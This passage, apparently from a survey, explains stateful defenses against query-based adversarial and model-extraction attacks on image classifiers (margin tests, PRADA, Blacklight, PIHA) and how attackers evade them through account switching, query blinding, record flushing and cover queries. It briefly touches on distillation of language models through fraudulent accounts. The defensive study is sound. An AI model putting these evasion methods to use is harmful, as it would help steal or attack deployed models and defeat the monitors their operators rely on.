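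Lee and colleagues object that the test may fire too late, because an attacker whose queries reach the boundary is already close to success and can switch to another account or to a copy of the model. The objection is stronger for soft-label attacks, which may need to cross the boundary only once, at the end. A hard-label attack reaches the boundary early, as the ten halvings between the cat and the bird did, and then needs hundreds or thousands more queries along it, during which a margin detector can fire.

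It is less clear how often the top-two test would fire on real attacks and on honest customers. Lee and colleagues compared their own detector with Blacklight, which looks for similar queries, but reported no detection or false positive rate for the top-two test.

Some attacks that copy neural networks may also leave fewer queries near the boundary than the test was designed for. Juuti and colleagues describe one that chooses a quarter of its queries at random and places the rest close to the boundary of the attacker's current copy. While the copy is poor, its boundary may be far from the real one. Another attack they describe starts from natural pictures and changes them by a fixed step, without first searching for the boundary.

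### Adding noise instead of raising an alarm

A service can also use closeness to the boundary to decide which answers to add noise to, without recording who sent each query. The defence by Zimmer and colleagues, which transforms only low-confidence inputs, works this way. Tondi and colleagues do not count detectors that give random answers near the boundary as "smart", because such detectors cannot determine whether they are under attack. These detectors also don't identify an account for the operator to ban. However, the noise affects even the attacker's first query near the boundary, and the attacker can't avoid it by using many accounts.

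Zheng and colleagues designed a layer of this kind to protect two-class models from copying. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, the layer changes the answers so that inputs near the boundary cannot be told apart. In tests described in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), the layer gave the wrong class with probability 0.48 inside the band around the boundary, so each answer there carried only about a thousandth of a bit of information.

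If the service adds new noise to each answer, an attacker at this error rate must repeat one query about 1,700 times for the majority answer to be right 95% of the time. Storing each answer and reusing it when the query repeats defeats plain repetition, and *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* reports that without such caching the layer failed against a later attack. The 2020 paper on theft protection reports that attackers could copy close to 90% of the model with enough queries. Noise therefore works better alongside a volume alarm, because averaging requires many requests.

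Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested a defense for image classifiers that adds random noise to all the class probabilities whenever the highest falls below a threshold. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 90–100% to at most 8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Untargeted attacks were harder to stop. One still succeeded on 96% of pictures and another on 38%, although raising the threshold to 0.4 reduced these rates to 0% and 30%.

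The threshold may explain part of the difference. Where two classes share nearly all the probability, each has a little under 0.5 at the boundary, so a threshold of 0.3 adds no noise there. The top-two test would include that part of the boundary. The threshold must be at least 0.5 to cover the whole boundary, but Aithal and Li found that thresholds above 0.6 reduced accuracy on ImageNet by nearly 5 points.

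Aithal and Li also gave some attackers far larger query budgets and varied the size of their steps, but neither change made much difference. They did not report a test in which the attacker repeats queries to average out the noise. Quiring and colleagues warn of a related weakness, known from watermarking, that an attacker can trace the edge of a randomised region as a substitute for the real boundary.

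### Innocent inputs that are hard to classify

A watermark designer can place the threshold where almost no legitimate files fall. Classifier designers have less freedom because, as Quiring and colleagues note, the boundary has to follow the training data. Where real classes overlap, as with two similar bird species, legitimate inputs will lie on or near the boundary.

Aithal and Li argue that adding noise to low-confidence answers does little harm, because ordinary inputs rarely produce them and the classifier often gets those inputs wrong anyway. Their accuracy figures broadly support this for ImageNet as a whole. But a 1.5-point loss in accuracy means that at least 1.5% of the test images had low confidence and would have been classified correctly without the noise.

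An average over all pictures is less reassuring for a margin detector, which evaluates accounts. Suppose the operator expects 5% of honest queries to fall in the band and sets the alarm at 14 or more out of 100. For a customer who matches that rate, about one batch in 2,000 causes a false alarm. If 15% of a customer's pictures are ambiguous, about two batches in three cause one. The wildlife group with its blurred night photographs might have 30%, and the alarm would fire on virtually every batch it sent. These customers would be flagged repeatedly, even if the false positive rate over all customers was low.

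Raising the limit for everyone would spare the wildlife group, but it would also let attackers send more queries before triggering the alarm. The operator could instead compare each account with its own history, so that a customer who has always sent ambiguous pictures doesn't trigger the alarm by sending more. But new accounts have no history, and a patient attacker could build one by uploading blurred photographs for a few weeks before starting the search.

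## How can near-duplicate queries be recognised within one account?

A similarity detector compares queries with one another and ignores the decision boundary, so it would probably not flag the wildlife group's varied photographs. Chen and colleagues designed their detector for a service that requires an account, and describe it as the first to use query history to detect a search for adversarial examples.

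### The average distance to 50 neighbours

The detector keeps a record of each account's recent queries. For each new picture *x*, it finds the 50 most similar pictures in that account's record, *x*₁ to *x*₅₀, and averages their distances from *x*:

*D*(*x*) = (1/50) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖, summed from *i* = 1 to 50.

If *D*(*x*) is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the service can close the account. *E* is an encoder, a small neural network that turns a picture into a list of 256 numbers. The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two such lists.

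Comparing pixels directly would be simpler, but changes that people barely notice can create a large pixel distance between two pictures. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, puts it 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, from the original. That is more than half of 5.07, the threshold Chen and colleagues needed when they tried the detector with pixel distances. The encoder also lets the service store the 256 numbers instead of customers' pictures.

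Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of pictures. A matching pair was a picture and an altered copy of it, for example rotated, cropped, brightened or speckled with noise. A non-matching pair was two different pictures. This method, called contrastive training, adjusts the encoder to reduce

‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the encodings of a matching pair, and *e*₃ and *e*₄ those of a non-matching pair. The first term pulls altered copies together. The second pushes different pictures apart, but only until they are √10, or about 3.2, from each other. Two different pictures at a distance of 2 add 10 − 4 = 6 to the sum, while at a distance of 4 they add nothing.

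Chen and colleagues used ordinary pictures to set the threshold, so that if the whole CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 pictures arrived in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them, or 50. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which makes the detector harder to avoid. This gain levelled off at about 50 neighbours, and using more would have delayed the first alarm.

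The 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to each innocent query, but customers lose their accounts over a single flag. If that risk were independent for each query, a customer would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tested queries. The risk is probably lower for someone who sends varied pictures, because a record of a few hundred queries contains fewer close matches than one of up to 50,000. It is much higher for the owner of a fixed security camera, whose 51st image could set off the alarm. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection, and Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

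### One alarm for every 51 queries

Chen and colleagues tested the detector with two targeted hard-label attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, neither of which could change any pixel value by more than 0.05. The Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary towards the original picture, while NES uses random samples to estimate which direction to move. Both succeeded every time because the test let them continue after each alarm.

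| Attack | Average queries | Average alarms | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |

The last column is the same for both attacks because the detector clears its record after each alarm. The next 50 queries refill the record, and the 51st is the first the detector can test. An attack of *Q* queries can therefore cause at most *Q*/51 alarms. Both attacks caused practically the maximum number of alarms, so NES caused more only because it sent more queries.

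Attacks with more varied queries can trigger fewer than the maximum number of alarms. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) used the same design against attackers who put a patterned frame around their own pictures to make someone else's classifier do a different job, such as grading retina scans. The detector raised between 68% and 97% of the maximum number of alarms.

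The lowest figures came from attackers who had prepared the frame on their own model and then sent only about six queries per scan at each step. The detector still fired about once every 70 to 75 queries, so most of the 50 neighbours must have come from other scans. The encoder in these tests had learned to place pictures of the same class close together, not just altered copies of one picture, which may be why it did the same with different scans in the same frame. A clinic that uploads one retina scan after another might also set off such a detector.

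### What an alarm costs the attacker

Chen and colleagues assume that the service closes an account at its first alarm, so the attacker has to open another to continue. The number of alarms is then roughly the number of accounts the attack uses up, and they treat it as the main measure of the defence. By this measure, the Boundary Attack needs 288 accounts to produce one altered picture.

Fake accounts can be cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives what sellers charge to verify one by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, so verifying 288 accounts would cost about $75 in the United States or $1,420 in Japan. These prices are for social networks, shops and similar platforms, and fake accounts would probably cost more on a service that also requires a payment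 card.

Faster attacks need fewer accounts. HopSkipJumpAttack averaged 1,205 queries on CIFAR-10, which would trigger at most 23 alarms. At the American price, 23 verifications cost about $6. Some attackers can also obtain far more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models.

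An attacker can also leave each account after 50 queries, before the detector has enough neighbours to run its test. The Boundary Attack would then need 295 accounts instead of 288 and would never set off an alarm. Single-account monitoring has the same weakness with language models. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that such monitors caught almost none of the simulated copying campaigns spread over 50 accounts.

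Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who has only one account and wants to avoid every alarm. They assumed, in the attacker's favour, that the attacker knows in advance which queries would set one off. Their most effective attack, which disguised its queries, would otherwise have caused 97 alarms. The estimate depends on the memory window:

- If the service keeps each query for 100 hours, the attacker must wait for the record to expire 97 times. This takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year.
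- If the service keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated ones, 97 times over. At Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this costs about $1,500, compared with $20 if there were no detector.

For an undisguised attack of 1,205 queries, the same calculation gives a wait of 96 days or a cost of $345. With ten accounts, the wait falls to under ten days.

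A 100-hour window in effect limits an account to about 50 near-duplicates every 100 hours, or 12 a day, without restricting varied pictures. Chen and colleagues estimate that storage costs the service at most $0.14 a month for an account that sends 1,800 queries a minute continuously.

### When the attacker disguises the queries

An attacker who knows about the detector can alter each picture before sending it, so that the queries look less alike but the classifier's answers stay mostly the same. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding and tested it with the NES attack.

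The first tests disguised the queries with mild versions of eight ordinary image alterations, including rotation, cropping and changes of brightness. One alteration, a form of random noise, stopped the attack from succeeding. With the other seven, successful attacks caused between 119 and 308 alarms on average, still about one for every 51 queries. Plain pixel distance worked equally well against these alterations, so the encoder added nothing here.

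It made a large difference when the disguises were stronger. The table compares the two versions of the detector, averaging over successful attacks only.

| Strong disguise | Attacks that succeeded | Queries | Highest possible number of alarms | Alarms with encoder | Alarms with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 43% | 24,500 | 480 | 481 | 60 |
| Scaled pixel values | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 504 | 88 |
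| Contrast | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 375 | 85 |
| Learned by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 263 | 97 | 12 |

(The 481 alarms exceed the maximum of 480 because the query counts are rounded.)

Chen and colleagues summarise the gain from the encoder as six to eight times as many alarms, but the figures show only about 4.4 times as many. The first three rows are also a favourable test, because the encoder's training included the same kinds of alteration.

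The encoder had not been trained on the learned disguise, which came from a neural network that Chen and colleagues trained to change each picture as much as possible without changing its class. With this disguise, alarms fell to one for every 138 queries, and the attack succeeded more often than with any other disguise. An attacker would still have used up nearly a hundred accounts. But the network had learned only to increase pixel distance, and Chen and colleagues expect that training it against a copy of the encoder could make the disguise more effective.

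All these tests used hard labels, meaning that the service returned only the predicted class. Chen and colleagues found that the detector fails when the service returns probabilities, because an attacker can then estimate the answer for one picture from the answers for pictures some distance away. A service that relies on this detector therefore has good reason to return only the class.

### Checking whether the distances look natural

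PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, also examines one account at a time, but it is meant to catch attackers who are copying a neural network. It checks for an unnatural pattern in the distances between queries, even if the queries are not especially close.

For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest stored query that the classifier put in the same class. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it tests whether they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Distances between random points in a box are nearly normal, and Juuti and colleagues expected the same of distances between honest customers' queries. Many copying attacks make new pictures by shifting old ones by a fixed step, so the same few distances recur and appear as spikes in the distribution.

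PRADA discards distances more than three standard deviations from the average and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic from the rest:

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, *x̄* is their average, and *a*ᵢ are constants based on the values expected in a sorted sample from a bell curve. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve well and lower when they fit poorly. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a cut-off.

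Juuti and colleagues tested two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German road signs. They used two published copying attacks, one by Tramèr and colleagues and one by Papernot and colleagues, and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The table shows how many queries each attack sent before PRADA raised an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of 50-query stretches of honest traffic in which PRADA raised at least one alarm.

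| Classifier and cut-off | False positive rate | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker began sending artificial pictures. Three of the attacks started with natural pictures, 100 for the digits and 430 for the road signs. Tramèr's attack started with 5,000 random pictures, so the alarm came late, but Juuti and colleagues point out that this attack is slow to copy a neural network.

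T-RND escaped detection at the lower cut-offs because its steps were large enough to resemble the natural distances between road-sign pictures. Raising the cut-off to 0.94 caught it, but caused many false alarms on one kind of honest traffic, in which Juuti and colleagues simulated a car photographing each sign 30 times as it approached. Pictures of the same sign are close together and pictures of different signs are far apart, so the distances do not form a bell curve. The 0.1% in the last row excludes this traffic. Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

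An attacker can fill in the missing parts of PRADA's bell curve by adding cover queries at suitable distances. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten cover queries for each useful one, and the simple methods they tried for producing such pictures failed. Cover queries do not dilute the evidence in the detector by Chen and colleagues, because the average includes only the 50 nearest neighbours and the near-duplicates remain the nearest. They help the attacker only if there are enough of them to push the near-duplicates out of the record.

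### Copying with ordinary pictures

An attacker can copy a classifier without using artificial pictures. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested an attack called Knockoff nets, which sends the classifier a large collection of natural pictures and trains a copy on its answers. Using 100,000 ImageNet pictures, they copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right 94.6% of the time, and the copy was right 88.2% of the time. The attacker chooses all the pictures before seeing any answers and doesn't need to include near-duplicates, so a similarity detector would find little.

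PRADA does poorly against this attack too. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works well against attacks that build artificial pictures from natural ones, but is insensitive to copying with natural pictures. *FDINet* (2023) reports that PRADA failed to detect copying attacks from batches of 50 queries, as expected, since PRADA is designed to start testing after 100 distances.

PRADA's assumption about honest customers may not hold for text either. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to text queries like those people send to language models. The procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams, slightly more than the 49.0% of attackers' streams it flagged.

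## How can near-duplicates be found across all accounts?

A detector that examines each account separately hardly slows an attacker who has several. Li and colleagues traced an attack that needed 322 answers to succeed against a service protected by Chen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector. Each time the service closed an account, the attacker continued from a new one. The service refused only 6 of the 328 queries, one for each account it closed, and the attack succeeded on the seventh account. Li and colleagues then ran eight attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same account switching. Success rates ranged from 85% to 100%, the same as with no detector, and PRADA did no better.

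A single record of every customer's queries would cover all accounts, but both of these detectors get slower as the record grows. With a million CIFAR-10 pictures on record, the nearest-neighbour detector took 12 seconds per query and PRADA took 3.4, which is 240 and 68 times the 50 milliseconds that the classifier itself takes. At that speed, a service that receives a million pictures a day would need about 139 computers running around the clock for the nearest-neighbour detector alone. PRADA also becomes less accurate with a shared record, because one attacker's queries barely change the overall distribution of distances.

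### Turning a picture into 50 numbers

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to make a shared record affordable. It reduces each query to a short fingerprint, stores the fingerprints from all accounts in one database, and ignores who sent them. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, it works as follows:

1. Blacklight adds a secret number to each of the picture's numbers, using the same secret pattern for every picture. Totals of 255 or more wrap round to start again from 0.
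2. It divides each total by 50 and drops the remainder, which leaves a whole number from 0 to 5.
3. It puts these whole numbers in a single row and takes every run of 20 neighbours as a segment. The segments overlap, each starting one place after the last, so there are 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 of them.
4. It passes each segment through a hash function, which turns it into a large number that looks random. Identical segments always give the same hash, while segments that differ at all give unrelated ones, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to its segment.
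5. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint.

Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier one.

Keeping the top 50 hashes is a way of sampling the segments. Because hashes look random, the choice doesn't depend on what the segments show, but two pictures with mostly the same segments will have mostly the same sample. If Blacklight instead drew 50 segments at random for each picture, even two identical pictures would share less than one segment on average.

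The table shows the first two steps for a row of ten numbers and a copy with each number changed by 1 to 3.

| Place in row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 87 | 140 | 203 | 61 | 118 | 174 | 33 | 95 | 226 |
| Secret pattern | 70 | 15 | 132 | 28 | 201 | 9 | 88 | 160 | 27 | 111 |
| Total after wrapping | 82 | 102 | 17 | 231 | 7 | 127 | 7 | 193 | 122 | 82 |
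| Original, rounded | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Altered copy | 15 | 84 | 142 | 205 | 62 | 121 | 173 | 31 | 97 | 223 |
| Altered copy, rounded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All ten numbers changed, but only the one in place 2 rounded to a different value, because its total fell from 102 to 99. With segments of three numbers instead of 20, the row has eight overlapping segments. The two that include place 2 get new hashes, and the other six keep theirs.

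Longer segments are easier to break, so real pictures must differ by less to match. If every number in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by 1 and the secret pattern is random, each number has about a 2.4% chance of crossing a rounding line, so a segment of 20 stays intact about 62% of the time. The two fingerprints then share about 31 hashes, enough for an alarm. If every number moves by 2, only about 38% of segments stay intact and the fingerprints share about 19 hashes, which is too few. Two pictures must therefore be much closer for Blacklight to match them than for a person to see them as alike.

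In tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight caught far fewer attack queries without rounding. The share it caught rose as the rounding step grew from 1 to 50, but larger steps helped little more against most attacks. As the step approached 100, Blacklight flagged more than 0.1% of innocent queries. The secret pattern makes it harder for an attacker to work out where the rounding boundaries fall.

Searching the database is fast because Blacklight files each fingerprint under every one of its hashes, as a book's index lists pages under each word. For a new query, it looks up the 50 hashes and counts how often each earlier query appears under them. On a desktop computer, fingerprinting and searching took 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image, and the time did not increase as the database grew to a million queries. Nearly all of that time was spent computing hashes. A graphics processor cut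 the total to 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 milliseconds for an ImageNet image.

Each fingerprint takes up at most 1.6 kilobytes, so a million need about 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million pictures a day for Facebook, and at that rate the database would grow by about 480 gigabytes a day. They expect a service to clear the database every day or two, so a new query can be matched only against queries received since the last clearing.

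### Eight attacks on four classifiers

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on classifiers for handwritten digits, German road signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran each of their eight attacks from 1,000 starting pictures, or 500 for ImageNet, and gave each run a random wrong class as its target. A run ended when it succeeded or reached 100,000 queries. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Success rate without Blacklight | Average queries before first detection | Share of attack queries flagged |
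|---|---|---|---|
| NES, soft labels | 100% | 2 | 98.3% |
| NES, hard labels | 89% | 2 | 98.7% |
| ECO | 89% | 2 | 99.4% |
| Boundary Attack | 95% | 25 | 64.4% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 100% | 7 | 97.1% |
| QEBA | 99% | 6 | 96.9% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8 | 96.8% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 7 | 97.3% |

Blacklight detected every attack run on all four classifiers. When the service refused the flagged queries, none of the 28,000 runs succeeded, even though the attackers kept sending queries up to the limit. Five of the attacks had succeeded on at least 99% of the ImageNet pictures with no defence. The result is little evidence of Blacklight's effect on attacks that mostly failed without it, such as hard-label NES, which had succeeded on only 1% of the digits.

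Blacklight did worst against the Boundary Attack, flagging about 64% of the attack's queries on the three classifiers for small pictures and 95% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues explain that Blacklight catches this attack later because it takes longer to get close to the original picture. When they let the attack run to a million queries, Blacklight flagged a larger share, between 70% and 97%, and the attack still never succeeded.

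### False alarms on look-alike pictures

With the limit at 25 shared hashes, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of the innocent queries drawn from each classifier's test pictures. These pictures have little in common, so Li and colleagues also tried harder cases.

They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for 20 words, such as "teapot" and "peacock", and sent Blacklight 80,000 photographs for each. On average it flagged 0.37% of them, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". They had first removed exact copies, about 1.3% of the photographs. Exact copies always match, so keeping them would have raised the average to about 1.7%. A service could avoid these extra alarms by returning its earlier answer whenever someone sends an identical picture, since an attacker learns nothing from getting the same answer twice.

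Video is a harder test because neighbouring frames can be almost identical. Li and colleagues extracted 587,137 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities and removed 33,227 exact copies. Blacklight flagged 1.74% of the remaining frames.

An ordinary perceptual hash does much worse on the same material. A perceptual hash is a short code designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or edits a picture, and companies use it to find copies of copyrighted or illegal images. Li and colleagues tested one called dhash, which flagged more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames because it matches pictures that look alike, and innocent customers send many such pictures.

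Blacklight has a different weakness, which is pictures with plain backgrounds. If two pictures are pure white in the same places, the segments from those places are identical, even if the rest of the pictures differ. Li and colleagues lengthened the segments from 20 to 50 for the handwritten digits because those pictures have large black backgrounds. An online shop that photographs all its products against the same digitally whitened background might cause frequent false alarms, but none of these tests included such pictures.

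### PIHA, a perceptual hash for detecting attacks

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) introduces a perceptual hash designed specifically to detect query attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. PIHA blurs the picture slightly and keeps only each pixel's hue, discarding saturation and brightness. It adds up the hues in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, then uses a standard method called local binary patterns to record whether each block's total is higher or lower than its neighbours'. Two pictures match if enough of these records are the same.

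Summing the pixels in each block makes PIHA less sensitive to random noise. A change that affects all 49 pixels in a block equally alters the total by 49 times the change in one pixel. Independent random changes partly cancel, so they typically alter the total by only about 7 times the change in one pixel. Noise that would stop many of Blacklight's segments from matching may therefore leave most of PIHA's comparisons unchanged.

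Hooda and colleagues compared PIHA and Blacklight by adding random noise to 100 pictures and checking how often each detector matched the noisy copy to the original. They measured false positives on up to a million other pictures. PIHA could detect more noisy copies than Blacklight on pictures 32 pixels square. On ImageNet, both did poorly once the typical change to each pixel value exceeded 1% of the full range, or about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. For both detectors, catching more noisy copies always meant flagging more unrelated pictures.

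Hooda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how well a similarity detector can do. If *M* is the average distance between innocent pictures and *α* is the false positive rate, the detector can catch a noisy copy at most as often as the noise is smaller than

(*K*ᵤ / *K*ₗ) × *M* / (1 − *α*),

where *K*ᵤ and *K*ₗ are the most and the least that the detector's features stretch the distance between two pictures. The ratio *K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ is at least 1, so the limit only matters when the noise is at least as large as the distance between innocent pictures. Consecutive queries in the attacks that Li and colleagues ran were 20 to 380 times closer than that. The proof thus leaves room for nearly perfect detection of these attacks, though it assumes features that change smoothly, which neither Blacklight's nor PIHA's do.

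### Lower figures from other groups

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a separate group, retested Blacklight and PIHA in *Query Provenance Analysis* while developing a rival detector. They ran each attack from 100 pictures and mixed its queries into innocent traffic, so that attack queries made up 1% of the total. PIHA did poorly on handwritten digits, probably because grey pictures have no hue, so they left it out of that test. PIHA would probably be a poor choice for an X-ray service for the same reason.

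On the three colour image datasets, Blacklight flagged 92% to 99% of the queries from four of the six attacks, close to the original results. The results for the other two attacks were very different. The table shows the share of those two attacks' queries that each detector flagged.

| Pictures | Attack | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 21% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | SurFree | 7% | 53% |
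| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 3% | 35% |
| ImageNet | SurFree | 5% | 6% |
| Celebrity faces | Boundary Attack | 1% | 69% |
| Celebrity faces | SurFree | 16% | 14% |

In the original tests, Blacklight flagged 97% to 98% of SurFree's queries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The goal of the attack may explain part of the difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran these two attacks untargeted, and SurFree averaged 167 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 1,396 in the targeted runs of the original tests. A shorter search probably includes fewer of the tiny late steps that Blacklight detects best.

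When a detector catches few attack queries, most of its alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries and 0.14% of innocent ones. There were 99 innocent queries for every attack query, so only 18% of the alarms were correct.

The video retest differed even more from the original. Li, Zhang and colleagues took 100 random videos from the same YouTube collection and sent every frame as a query. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%, whereas Blacklight had flagged only 1.74% in the original test. Exact copies cannot explain all of this difference, because even if the original test had kept them and Blacklight had flagged every one, its figure would have been only about 7.3%. The way each group extracted or resized the frames may also have mattered. A company that expects video would do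 better to measure the rate on its own traffic than to rely on either figure.

Fixed cameras cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues mixed 2,000 camera stills into 5,000 ordinary pictures and found that the stills caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. Changing Blacklight's settings removed the false alarms but reduced the share of attack queries it caught from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10, and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet.

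Studies agree more closely on how soon Blacklight fires. *AdvQDet* (2024) presents another detector that pools all users' queries, and reports that Blacklight almost never fires within the first five queries of HopSkipJumpAttack, QEBA or SurFree. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that Blacklight took six to eight queries on average. AdvQDet's detector took an average of 2.66 queries across the attacks in its tests. A delay of a few queries matters little when an attack needs a thousand, but Li, Zhang and colleagues found that some attacks fool the classifier on certain CIFAR-10 pictures within ten queries.

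### What to do with a flagged query

Li and colleagues compared three responses: banning the account, returning misleading answers, and refusing the flagged query.

They advise against bans because a customer could lose the whole account over one false alarm, while a determined attacker can open another. At the 0.37% false-alarm rate on the Flickr photographs, a customer who uploads 1,000 photographs would very probably be banned. A shared record also makes it harder to know whom to ban. Blacklight treats both pictures in a match as attack queries, but the earlier one may be an innocent customer's photograph that the attacker copied and altered.

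Misleading answers could waste an attacker's time, as random classes did when Quiring and colleagues returned them to someone copying a decision tree. They might also help the service identify the attacker. But the service must compute more and keep more records to produce them, and it must never return a correct answer by accident. They are also the worst response to a false alarm, because an innocent customer gets a wrong answer and has no reason to doubt it.

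Li and colleagues therefore refuse each flagged query and leave the account open. The customer with 1,000 photographs would lose about four answers. Refusal also works the same way no matter how many accounts the attacker has, so the service doesn't need to find the fake ones.

They argue that refusal stops attacks only if the detector catches a high share of the queries, but which queries it catches seems to matter at least as much. HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,205 answers on average for a CIFAR-10 picture, and Blacklight missed 2.9% of its queries. If the missed queries had been as useful as the rest, the attacker would have had enough answers after about 42,000 queries, well within the limit of 100,000, yet no run succeeded. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that none of the ordinary attacks in their retest succeeded against Blacklight or PIHA, even where the detectors flagged only a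 few percent of the queries. The likely reason is that the detectors catch the queries closest to earlier ones, which are the small probes an attacker needs to follow the decision boundary.

An attacker can learn from a refusal that the query was too close to an earlier one, and later attacks exploit this. The attacker can also keep trying from the same account. A service could count refusals and have someone review any account with an unusually high share of refused queries. In 1,000 queries, the customer with ordinary photographs would have about four refusals and an attacker running HopSkipJumpAttack about 970. The owner of a fixed camera might also have hundreds of refusals, so the reviewer would need to look at the pictures before closing an account.

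## What do the order and geometry of the queries reveal?

A similarity detector flags both a fixed camera's stills and an attacker's probes because the images in each set are nearly identical. The attacker's queries also form patterns. Blends of a cat and a bird lie on a straight line, random probes scatter evenly around one point, and each new step depends on the classifier's answers to earlier queries. Detectors that look for these patterns might catch attackers who keep their queries further apart, and avoid flagging some customers whose pictures merely look alike.

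### Three pictures on a line

Tondi and colleagues designed a test for line searches, such as the ten halvings between the cat and the bird. Every blend in that search is a weighted average of the two end pictures, so anyone who has those two can calculate it, which they couldn't do for an unrelated picture. Three pictures on a line therefore span only two dimensions, rather than the three that independent pictures would span.

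Suppose each picture has just five numbers, with the picture's average already subtracted.

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (A) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Bird (B) | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Half-and-half blend (M) | 3 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The test calculates the covariance of every pair of queries, which is high if the two pictures are bright and dark in the same places. For pictures *x* and *y* with *L* numbers each, it is

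Σ *x*ₖ *y*ₖ / (*L* − 1), summed from *k* = 1 to *L*.

The covariance of A with itself is (16 + 0 + 16 + 4 + 4)/4 = 10, and the covariance of A with B is (8 + 0 + 8 − 8 − 8)/4 = 0. These are entries in a covariance matrix.

| | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| M | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 15, 10 and 0. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest variance of any weighted combination of the queries whose squared weights add up to 1. It is 0 here because A + B − 2M is zero in every position. Three independent pictures, each with thousands of numbers and a variance of 10, would have three eigenvalues close to 10, because no combination of them cancels out.

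A real attacker must round each blend to whole pixel values, so the cancellation is never perfect. If rounding adds a variance of 1 to the blend, the smallest eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 0.65, which is still far below 10. The test raises an alarm when the smallest eigenvalue falls below a threshold.

Barni and colleagues introduced an earlier line-search test alongside their closeness test. Both were designed for batches that were entirely honest or entirely hostile. In simulations with three queries of 20,000 numbers each, the line-search test missed about one attack in 10⁵⁰ while flagging one honest batch in 10²⁰.

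### Hiding the line among cover queries

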